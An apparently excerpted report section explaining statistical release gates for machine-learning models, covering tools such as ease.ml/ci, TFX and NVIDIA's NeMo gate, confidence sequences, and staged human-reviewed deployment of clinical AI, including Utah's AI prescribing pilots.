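When a score can help keep someone in jail, excluding an uncertified group while collecting more data is usually safer than releasing the score for that group with a warning. A warning is easier to defend when a person can quickly check and reverse the system's mistakes, or when the group would otherwise get no service. As with the threshold, the organisation should choose between these options before the test.

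## Software that blocks a model release automatically

Software teams have long used automated tests to decide whether to accept a change. In continuous integration, developers add their changes to a shared code base at least once a day, and each change triggers a fixed set of tests. If a change fails, the system blocks it. Several tools now do the same for machine-learning models. A regulator usually makes one decision about a device, but an automated gate may test a new model every day, often on the same test data.

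### ease.ml/ci: a tolerance in every rule

In 2019, Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, presented what they believed was the first continuous integration system for machine learning. Its rules can use the accuracy of the new model, the accuracy of the old one, and the share of predictions on which the two differ. One of their example specifications, written out in words, is:

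- Accept the new model only if it is at least two percentage points more accurate than the old one.
- Estimate the improvement to within one point.
- Keep the chance of a wrong acceptance to 1 in 10,000.
- If the result is unclear, reject the model.
- Tell the developer immediately whether the model passed.
- Use the test set up to 32 times, then ask for a new one.

The tolerance raises the observed improvement needed to pass from two points to three. The system puts an interval of one point on either side of the observed improvement, and the model passes only if the whole interval is above two points. If the observed improvement is below one point, the model fails. Between one and three points, the result is "unknown", which this specification also treats as a failure.

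A user can also choose to accept unknown results. Renggli and colleagues suggest this setting for catching obviously broken models. It would make a poor release gate because, like the British face-recognition test, it accepts a system whenever the data are too weak to show that it fails.

The main cost is labelling. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any measurement with a known range, gives the number of labelled cases needed to estimate one accuracy to within ε with error rate δ:

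n = ln(1/δ) ÷ (2ε²).

With ε at one percentage point and δ at 1 in 10,000, the required sample size is about 46,000. The example specification compares two accuracies and allows 32 uses of the test set, which raises the requirement to about 642,000.

Renggli and colleagues reduce the number of test cases needed by using the overlap between the models' answers. When both models give the same answer, that case adds nothing to the difference in their accuracy, whatever the right answer is. If the models disagree on at most 10% of cases, the difference can't vary much, and a tighter formula (Bennett's inequality) lowers the requirement to about 67,000 cases for all 32 uses. The system can check the 10% limit without labels.

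People also need to label only the cases on which the models disagree. For a single comparison, that means 2,188 labels out of about 21,900 cases, or three hours' work at five seconds per label. This figure doesn't allow for repeated use, and with the allowance for 32 uses, testing a new model could take up to about 6,800 labels.

The team tried the system on eight successive models from a 2019 competition to recognise emotions in messages. The rule required a two-point improvement with a two-point tolerance. The competition's test set had 5,509 labels, enough for the 4,713 the system needed but far fewer than the 44,268 that Hoeffding's inequality would require. All three versions of the rule left the seventh model in use. The developer would have preferred the eighth, but the test results supported keeping the seventh.

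The rules cover only accuracy on the whole test set. They can't be applied to a subset of it, so a model could pass by gaining three points overall while getting much worse for a small group.

### TensorFlow Extended: slices judged on the point estimate

TensorFlow Extended (TFX) is a set of tools for building and releasing models. Its Evaluator compares a new model with the one in use and marks it as "blessed" if it meets the developer's criteria, which allows the next tool to release it. TensorFlow's *The Evaluator TFX Pipeline Component* gives an example that in effect requires accuracy to be at least 50% and no lower than the present model's, both overall and for trips that start in each hour of the day. The Evaluator checks every listed metric on every listed slice, so this is a pass-all rule with up to 25 parts.

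TensorFlow's *tfma.ConfidenceIntervalOptions* lists two ways the library behind the Evaluator can calculate 95% confidence intervals. The jackknife divides the data into parts and recalculates the metric with each part left out in turn. The Poisson bootstrap resamples the data by giving each case a random number of copies, averaging one. Version 0.23 made the jackknife the default and cut the number of parts from 100 to 20. Using fewer parts made the intervals less accurate but allowed the library to compute them for smaller slices.

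However, the library uses the point estimate to decide whether a model passes. According to its release notes, *RELEASE.md*, version 0.26 added thresholds for metrics with intervals, "based on its unsampled_value", which TensorFlow's *tfma.types.ValueWithTDistribution* defines as the value calculated without bootstrapping. The notes for later versions, up to 0.39, list no change to this rule, and TensorFlow's guide to model validation describes only comparisons between a metric's value and a threshold. MLflow, another tool for managing models, also compares a metric's value with a threshold.

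This can cause errors in both directions. The 50% floor would accept a slice whose true accuracy was just below 50% nearly half the time. The no-regression rule blocks almost every model that is only as good as the old one. Suppose the two models are equally accurate in all 24 hourly slices and disagree on 40 cases in each. The new model has a 56% chance of doing at least as well as the old one in any one slice, but only about one chance in a million in all 24. A developer would soon have to loosen the rule, and couldn't tell from the point estimate how far to loosen it.

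The library stores each confidence interval alongside its metric, so a team could add a step that checks the lower bound for each slice and stops the release if any is below the threshold.

### NVIDIA's gate and its "insufficient evidence" outcome

NVIDIA's NeMo Evaluator includes a gate for language models that compares a new version with a baseline on several benchmarks. A typical use is to check a model after compressing it to run more cheaply. Compression may leave general knowledge intact but damage mathematical reasoning, which an average over all the benchmarks could hide. The example policy in NVIDIA's *Implementing Quality Gates* sets these limits:

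| Benchmark | Tier | Largest drop allowed |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) and GPQA (graduate-level science) | Critical | 1 point |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Critical | 1 point, and also 2% of the old score if that score was below 20% |
| HumanEval (programming) | Supporting | 1.5 points |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | Advisory | No effect on the release |

AIME has an extra limit because a one-point drop matters more when the old score is low. A drop from 10% to 9% loses a tenth of the correct answers, while a drop from 80% to 79% loses an eightieth.

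Critical and supporting benchmarks can both block a release. The gate returns "no-go" if any of them exceeds its limit or is missing. Otherwise, it returns "inconclusive" if any has insufficient evidence. By default, either verdict stops an automated pipeline.

The gate calculates a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the models, but NVIDIA defines a pass and a breach by the observed difference alone. In NVIDIA's sample output, GPQA passes because its drop of 0.8 points is within the one-point limit. If the two models disagreed on 10% of questions, the test would need about 68,000 questions, rather than GPQA's 448, for the lower bound on the change to stay within that limit too.

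The "insufficient evidence" outcome does little to fix this. NVIDIA writes that the gate can tell a breach from a drop that is not significant because the sample is small, but in its table of outcomes it counts evidence as insufficient only if there are fewer than ten paired items or the file of individual results is missing. HumanEval has 164 problems, so it has enough evidence by this standard whenever that file is present. If the old and new models disagree on 16 of those problems, the new one has a 23% chance of breaching the 1.5-point limit even if the two are equally good, and a 39% chance of passing even if it is truly 2.4 points worse.

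NVIDIA handles this outcome better in a companion tool for investigating changes on one benchmark. According to NVIDIA's *Comparing Evaluation Runs*, the tool returns "inconclusive" when there are too few paired results to detect a drop of the chosen size. It uses McNemar's test, which counts only the items on which the old and new models disagree and checks whether the new model got significantly more of them wrong than right. With 16 disagreements on HumanEval, the true drop would have to be about six points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level.

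A gate based on the confidence interval would return one of three verdicts: pass if the whole interval is within the allowed drop, block if the whole interval is beyond it, and inconclusive otherwise. This would avoid overstating the evidence but leave many benchmarks inconclusive. Even if the two models were equally good, a team would need about 2,750 problems for an 80% chance of showing that HumanEval performance had fallen by less than 1.5 points. The team could allow a larger drop, find more problems or make the benchmark advisory.

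The policy also applies to whole benchmarks, so MMLU-Pro's average can hide a drop in one subject. A team could avoid this by setting up each important subject as a separate benchmark. Adding benchmarks that measure similar abilities gives less extra protection than adding the same number that measure different ones, for the reasons Pollanen gives for correlated tests.

*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) addresses the related problem of deciding whether a classifier still works on a new user's unlabelled data. The filter runs a non-inferiority test and returns "suitable" if the classifier passes and "inconclusive" otherwise. It estimates accuracy from signs such as the model's confidence, so the guarantee depends on those signs being equally reliable in the new setting, which the user can't fully check without labels.

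### Why pairing needs fewer items

Suppose a team gives 1,600 questions to its old model and a replacement. The replacement may be up to two points less accurate.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 1,198 | 82 |
| Old model wrong | 78 | 242 |

The old model gets 1,280 right (80%) and the new one 1,276 (79.75%), so the observed drop is a quarter of a point. The paired standard error depends on the 160 disagreements. It is approximately

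√(160 ÷ 1,600²) = 0.79 points.

The one-sided 95% lower bound on the change is −0.25 − 1.645 × 0.79 = −1.55 points, so the new model passes. If the team treated the scores as coming from separate sets of questions, the standard error would be 1.42 points and the lower bound would be −2.6 points, so the model would fail.

If the models are equally good, the paired analysis needs about 1,550 questions for an 80% chance of passing, and the unpaired analysis needs about 4,950 for each model. Pairing needs fewer because the models tend to get the same questions right or wrong, and those questions contribute nothing to the difference in their scores. If the models disagreed on 32% of questions, as two unrelated models with 80% accuracy would, pairing would not reduce the number needed. The paired bootstrap gives a similar bound and also works for scores that are not simply right or wrong.

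### Twenty candidates on one test set

A 5% false-pass rate applies to one candidate. Suppose a team tests 20 models that are all exactly at the threshold. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Results on the same questions tend to be correlated, which lowers this chance, but it is usually still well above 5%.

The team can restore the guarantee with a Bonferroni correction, which splits the error budget across the 20 candidates and tests each at 0.25%. This is enough if the team chooses all the candidates before seeing any results. In practice, a developer who learns that one model failed will change the next one. Over many rounds, the models can adapt to quirks of the test set without getting better at the task.

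Renggli and colleagues handle this by counting the possible histories. If the developer learns only whether each model passed, 20 tests can produce at most 2²⁰ sequences of results, or about a million. Each sequence leads to a particular next model, so the team can divide the 5% among all of them. This sounds ruinous, but the required sample grows only with the logarithm of the number of histories. The table shows the approximate number of cases needed for an 85% threshold, with an 80% chance of passing a model whose true accuracy is 90%:

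| How the team uses the test set | Error rate for each test | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 5% | 283 |
| 20 candidates, results withheld from the developer | 0.25% | 630 |
| 20 candidates, developer told of each failure, new test set after the first pass | 0.25% | 630 |
| 20 candidates, developer told of every pass and failure | 5% ÷ 2²⁰ | 1,860 |
| 20 candidates, new test set each time | 0.25% | 12,600 in total |

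The third row suits a team that is trying to release one good model. A test set can't be used again after a success, so while it remains in use, every earlier result must have been a failure. This leaves only one possible sequence of earlier results at each step.

These guarantees no longer hold if the developer learns more than whether the model passed. NVIDIA advises teams to investigate a blocked model by looking at the individual questions it got wrong. This helps them repair the model, but they need new questions to test the repair, just as they need new cases to test a slice found by searching. The policy file has no setting to limit how many times a team uses a benchmark, so the team has to keep count.

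Other methods for reusing a test set also limit what model developers can learn from it. Renggli and colleagues drew on the Ladder, which Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed for competition leaderboards in 2015. The Ladder reports a new score only when a model beats the previous best by a set margin. The reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published the same year, adds random noise to the results it returns.

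ease.ml/ci raises an alarm when the test set reaches its limit and the team needs new data. The team can then give the old set to the developers for their own experiments. Renggli and colleagues consider 30,000 to 60,000 new labels a month reasonable, because two to four engineers could produce them in a day at two seconds per label. That speed may be realistic for simple photographs, but not for legal contracts or medical scans.

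### Bounds that allow repeated looks

A team can also check one candidate repeatedly as its test results accumulate, but the guarantee of an ordinary confidence interval doesn't cover repeated checks. If the team recalculates a 95% interval after each tenth of the data, the chance that at least one of the ten intervals misses the true value is about 19%. If the team keeps adding data and recalculating without limit, an interval will eventually miss.

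A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at most a 5% chance that any of them ever misses the true value. The team can therefore check the results after every case and decide whether to stop or collect more.

One way to build such a sequence is to imagine a sceptic who bets against a claimed value. Suppose the claim is that a system's accuracy is 85% or less. The sceptic starts with 1 unit of money, multiplies it by 0.95 ÷ 0.85 = 1.118 after each right answer and by 0.05 ÷ 0.15 = 0.333 after each wrong one. If true accuracy is 85%, these bets are fair, and if it is lower, the sceptic loses on average. By Ville's inequality, if the claim is true, the chance that the sceptic's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The gate can therefore release the system as soon as the money reaches 20 units, with a false-pass rate of at most 5%.

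A system with no errors passes this gate after 27 cases, compared with 19 for the exact bound at a fixed sample size. Each error adds about ten to the number of correct answers needed. A system with a true accuracy of 95% takes about 60 cases on average, about as many as a fixed-size test needs for 80% power.

The 5% limit holds however the sceptic bets, provided each bet comes before the result, but the choice of bets affects how soon a good system passes. These bets suit a system with 95% accuracy. If true accuracy were 90%, each bet would still be favourable on average, but the stakes are so high that the sceptic's money would tend to shrink over many cases, so the sceptic would have to bet less on each one. A practical method adjusts the bets as results arrive and repeats the calculation for every possible accuracy. The values not yet ruled out form the confidence sequence.

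Even with a confidence sequence, testing more candidates requires stronger evidence for each one. With 20 candidates, the sceptic's money would have to reach 400 units for each, and an error-free system would need 54 cases instead of 27.

### Gated deployment

Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, apply this method to systems that choose an action for each user and then see how well it worked, such as a website that picks which article to show. The present system keeps making the choices while the new one waits in a staging area. The gate estimates the difference between them from the present system's records:

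1. Release the new system as soon as the lower bound on its improvement is above zero.
2. Discard it as soon as the upper bound is below zero.
3. Otherwise, keep collecting data.

The records cover only what happened after the current system's choices, so the method weights each result. If the current system had a 20% chance of choosing an article and the new system would have had a 60% chance, the result counts three times. A result gets zero weight if the new system would never have made the choice that led to it.

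The researchers tested the gate on a simulated task, recognising handwritten digits, in which the new system was right about 17 percentage points more often. With a 1% error rate, the gate approved the new system after 657 cases. An ordinary A/B test, which gives each system to half the users, needed 440 cases with its own confidence sequence. But the A/B test would expose 220 users to the new system before anyone knew whether it was better, while the gate would expose none.

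A gap of 17 points is unusually large. Because the required sample grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, detecting an improvement of 1.7 points could take around a hundred times as many cases. The present system also has to try every option that the new one might choose. In the experiment, it chose partly at random and picked each digit at least 1% of the time. Random choices are harmless when selecting articles, but a hospital could not give patients random treatments to collect such data.

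The original method assumes that the current system and its users do not change during data collection. In 2022, Ian Waudby-Smith and colleagues, including all three people who wrote the earlier paper, extended the method to systems that keep learning and users who change over time.

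## Clinical AI released in stages, with people checking the rest

A deployment gate can also release a system for part of its work and leave the rest to people. A hospital might accept an AI's answer when its confidence is high and send the other cases to a clinician. A regulator might let an AI act alone only after doctors have checked its first few hundred decisions. Either way, patients depend on the reviewers as well as the AI, and a confidence bound on the AI's results does not measure how well the reviewers perform.

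### How READY splits the cases

*READY or Not*, by researchers at the AI company Scale AI and two US universities, tests this kind of split on CliniCARE-Bench, a set of 750 cases for auditing hospital records. One question is whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. An AI agent searches the patient's record, applies the clinical standard and answers "yes", "no", "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous". It also gives its confidence as a percentage.

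If a system's confidence in its answer reaches a cut-off, the hospital accepts the answer. Otherwise a clinician reviews the case. The researchers split the cases at random into two halves of 375, chose each system's cut-off on the first half and tested it unchanged on the second.

The threshold in the main analysis is 76% accuracy across all cases, reviewed and unreviewed. No clinicians reviewed the cases, so the researchers assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time. They chose the cut-off that sent the fewest cases to review while keeping estimated accuracy on the first half at 81% or more. The extra five points allow for the chance that a cut-off did well on that half partly by luck. Over a range of thresholds, 95% of the frozen cut-offs met the threshold with this margin, compared with 46% without it.

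Claude Sonnet 5 shows how the bound works. It handled 264 of the held-out cases alone and got 221 right, or 83.7%, which gives an exact one-sided 95% lower bound of 79.5%. The other 111 cases (29.6%) went to review. The bound for all cases is therefore

0.704 × 79.5% + 0.296 × 90% = 82.6%,

which clears 76%. The formula treats the 90% as a known fact.

### Who qualified

In the table below, the two columns on unreviewed cases are calculated from the published totals. The last column shows how accurate reviewers must be for the system to pass.

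| System | Sent to review | Unreviewed cases right | Lower bound, unreviewed | All cases right | Lower bound, all cases | Reviewer accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 10.9% | 74.6% | 70.3% | 76.2% | 72.5% | Cannot pass |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.3% | 82.7% | 78.7% | 84.3% | 81.1% | 66.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.4% | 82.1% | 78.0% | 83.9% | 80.7% | 69.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.6% | 83.7% | 79.5% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
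| GPT-5.6-Sol | 32.5% | 81.4% | 76.9% | 84.2% | 81.2% | 74.1% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 33.9% | 76.2% | 71.3% | 80.9% | 77.7% | 85.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37.1% | 79.2% | 74.4% | 83.2% | 80.2% | 78.7% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 38.4% | 81.8% | 77.1% | 85.0% | 82.1% | 74.2% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 38.7% | 81.3% | 76.6% | 84.7% | 81.8% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2% | 78.1% | 73.1% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 41.6% | 72.1% | 66.7% | 79.6% | 76.4% | 89.0% |
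| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 44.0% | 79.0% | 73.9% | 83.9% | 81.0% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 49.1% | 80.1% | 74.8% | 85.0% | 82.2% | 77.3% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 61.9% | 83.2% | 77.2% | 87.4% | 85.1% | 75.2% |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 67.7% | 77.7% | 70.6% | 86.0% | 83.7% | 78.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 100% | None | None | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

Fifteen of the 16 systems qualified. GLM-5.2 passed on the point estimate but failed on the confidence bound. Even perfect reviewers could not have made it qualify, because they would have seen only 41 cases.

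None of the systems would have passed without reviewers. GPT-5.5, the most accurate, got 76.5% of the held-out cases right on its own, with a lower bound of about 73%.

Gemini-3.1-Pro has the best result in the table because every case was sent to human review. It stated only five different confidence levels across the 750 cases, and no available cut-off that let it decide some cases alone met the target. Its 90% is therefore the figure assumed for reviewers, and the researchers mark the result as "not a deployment".

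How well the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones matters as much as accuracy. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on the first half, at 72.5% and 72.8%. But the confidence score's AUC, a measure of this separation, was 0.68 for Sonnet 5 and 0.60 for GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.4 needed a third more review. This comparison depends on the two systems being about equally accurate, which they may not be. On the held-out half, Sonnet 5 was right on 75.2% of cases and GPT-5.4 on 69.3%.

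Which systems pass depends on the threshold. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2 fail at 71%. All 16 systems pass at 80%, but only because the stricter target sends more cases to review, including every case for the three Gemini systems.

### A good total with weak unreviewed cases

The gate applies to all cases together, so reviewers' assumed success can make up for poor results on unreviewed cases. GPT-5.6-Luna qualified even though it was right on only 72.1% of its unreviewed cases, below the 76% threshold. Of the 14 systems that qualified while handling some cases without review, seven had a lower confidence bound below 76% on those cases.

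This matters because a clinician's accuracy on reviewed cases doesn't help the patients whose cases the AI handles alone. A safer gate would treat unreviewed cases as a subgroup and require their lower confidence bound to clear the threshold too.

Confidence bounds are wider for small patient groups. If a group made up a tenth of the cases, Sonnet 5 would handle about 26 of that group's cases on its own. If it got 22 of them right (85%), the lower bound on its accuracy would be about 68%.

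Results can also be split into subgroups by answer. Across all systems, "yes" answers were right 86% of the time and "no" answers 66%, although average stated confidence was 89% for both. A wrong "no" in the kidney example could mean the hospital overlooks an injury. "Lack of data" answers were right 54% of the time and "medically ambiguous" ones 34%.

For comparison, the researchers tested a policy that sends every answer of the last two kinds to review, whatever its confidence. It needed slightly less review on average (49% of cases against 53%), although they had expected it to waste reviewers' time. They attribute this to how often those answers were wrong. Under this policy, 14 systems qualified at 76%, while GPT-5.6-Luna and GLM-5.2 failed.

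The review rate also depends on what counts as a right answer. About 22% of all runs had a serious flaw in how the agent investigated the case, sometimes even when its verdict was correct. Counting those runs as failures raised the average review rate from 53% to 70%.

### When reviewers are wrong

Reviewers see the hard cases, and Sonnet 5's answers were right on 61 of the 111 it sent to review (55%). To reach 90% accuracy on these cases, clinicians would have to keep all 61 right answers and correct about 39 of the 50 wrong ones.

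This table shows how the total changes if they do worse:

| Reviewers' accuracy | Sonnet 5, all cases | GPT-5.6-Luna, all cases |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85.6%, passes | 79.6%, passes |
| 80% | 82.6%, passes | 75.4%, fails |
| 70% | 79.7%, passes | 71.3%, fails |
| They approve every AI answer | 75.2%, fails | 63.7%, fails |

If reviewers change no right answers, they need to correct about 28% of Sonnet 5's mistakes for the system to pass the gate, compared with about 77% of GPT-5.6-Luna's.

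Human review may well be less effective than planned. *READY or Not* cites Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 studies, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Reviewers may trust the AI too much, as some British police investigators did with face-recognition results. They may also lack the time or information to find a mistake.

The assumption also affects the choice of cut-off. If the researchers assume 80% instead of 90%, the average share of cases reviewed across all thresholds rises from 53% to 76%. A more optimistic assumption therefore leaves more cases unchecked.

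A hospital could measure the clinicians' accuracy instead of assuming it. Suppose clinicians reviewed Sonnet 5's 111 cases and got 100 right. The whole system would then have 321 right answers out of 375. The exact lower bound would be about 82%, almost the same as before, but it would also cover the clinicians' answers.

### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults without a doctor's visit. The pilot includes only treatments applied to the skin and does not cover severe acne. The AI uses photographs of the face and structured clinical data to choose from a list of approved treatments.

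ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

1. A physician approves each prescription before it goes to the patient, for the first 100 patients.
2. The AI issues prescriptions alone, and a physician reviews them afterwards each day. This stage covers 500 patients, although Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, ends it at the 500th patient overall.
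3. A physician reviews a sample each week.

The state's contract with Nolla, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts 12 months. It requires Nolla to follow a safety protocol in the attached Schedule B, where any numerical criteria for moving between stages would belong. All parties must sign any change to the protocol. Nolla may not use its terms of service to escape liability for harm, which gives it a reason to be careful even when no physician is checking.

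ASCO AI in Oncology's account gives the number of patients in the first two stages but no error rate that would stop the AI from advancing. If reaching that number were the only requirement, the stages would not be deployment gates, because the AI would advance regardless of what the physicians found.

A state also cannot waive federal rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the AI is a medical device that needs FDA review.

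### What an error-free stage would show

Suppose the physicians find no errors. By the rule of three, zero errors in 100 patients leaves error rates up to about 3% possible, and zero in 500 leaves rates up to about 0.6%. The table adds a slice that makes up a tenth of patients, and the effect of physicians who notice only half the errors:

| Patients without a detected error | Highest plausible error rate | If physicians notice half |
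|---|---|---|
| 100, everyone in the first stage | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| 10, the slice | 26% | 52% |
| 500, everyone | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 50, the slice | 5.8% | 12% |

Skin tone is an obvious thing to check because the AI works partly from photographs. If a tenth of patients had dark skin and the AI chose the wrong treatment for one in ten of them, it would have a 35% chance of completing the first stage without an error in that group. To rule out a 5% error rate in the group, physicians would have to check 59 of its patients without finding an error. If patients arrived at random, they would need to check about 590 in total to reach 59. The state could instead keep the first stage open for each important group until that group reached its own quota.

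The first stage is unlikely to be error-free if every disagreement counts as an error. Nolla told reporters that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. At 96% agreement, physicians would disagree with the AI on about four of every 100 patients, and the chance of no disagreement in 100 patients would be under 2%. Some disagreements between doctors are harmless, so the protocol needs to define which ones count. Comparing the AI with physicians' usual judgement would also miss any errors that both make.

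### Numerical gates in other Utah pilots

Another Utah pilot, in mental health care, does have numerical criteria. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the AI must reach more than 98% agreement with physicians on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

These criteria use the point estimate. The AI passes the first with up to four disagreements in 250, so an AI with a true agreement rate of only 97% would pass about 13% of the time. For the exact lower confidence bound to clear the same thresholds, physicians could disagree with the AI on at most one of the first 250 requests and four of the next 1,000. Under this much stricter rule, an AI with a true agreement rate of 99% would usually fail the first test, so the state would need larger samples or lower thresholds.

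A third pilot, with the company Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that physicians must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI can renew drugs in that class on its own. Assessing each class separately is sensible because good results with one kind of drug cannot make up for a lack of evidence on another. If physicians find no errors in 250 renewals, the upper bound on the error rate for that class is 1.2%.

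In the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of Doctronic's recommendations to renew, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. That would fall well short of the 98% in the mental health pilot. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board wrote to the state with concerns about the Doctronic pilot. The state's reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), explains that complex or conflicting cases must go to a physician. This resembles READY's split, and the safety of both depends on how reliably the system recognises a difficult case.

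### Why a weekly sample is a weak backstop

After the first 250 renewals, Doctronic's physicians check a random sample of about 10%. If the acne pilot did the same with 200 prescriptions a week, a physician would check 20, including about two from a subgroup that makes up a tenth of the patients. If the AI started to choose the wrong treatment for one in ten patients in that subgroup, each week's sample would have a 19% chance of including a mistake. A physician who recognised every mistake would find the first after about five weeks on average, by which time around ten patients would have received the wrong treatment.

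Checking ten prescriptions from the slice and ten from everyone else would take the same time and raise the weekly chance to 65%. The state would also need a confidence bound that stays valid under repeated checks, because it would check the results every week. If Nolla changed the AI during the pilot, the earlier error-free cases would not count as evidence for the new version, and the physicians would have to start again.
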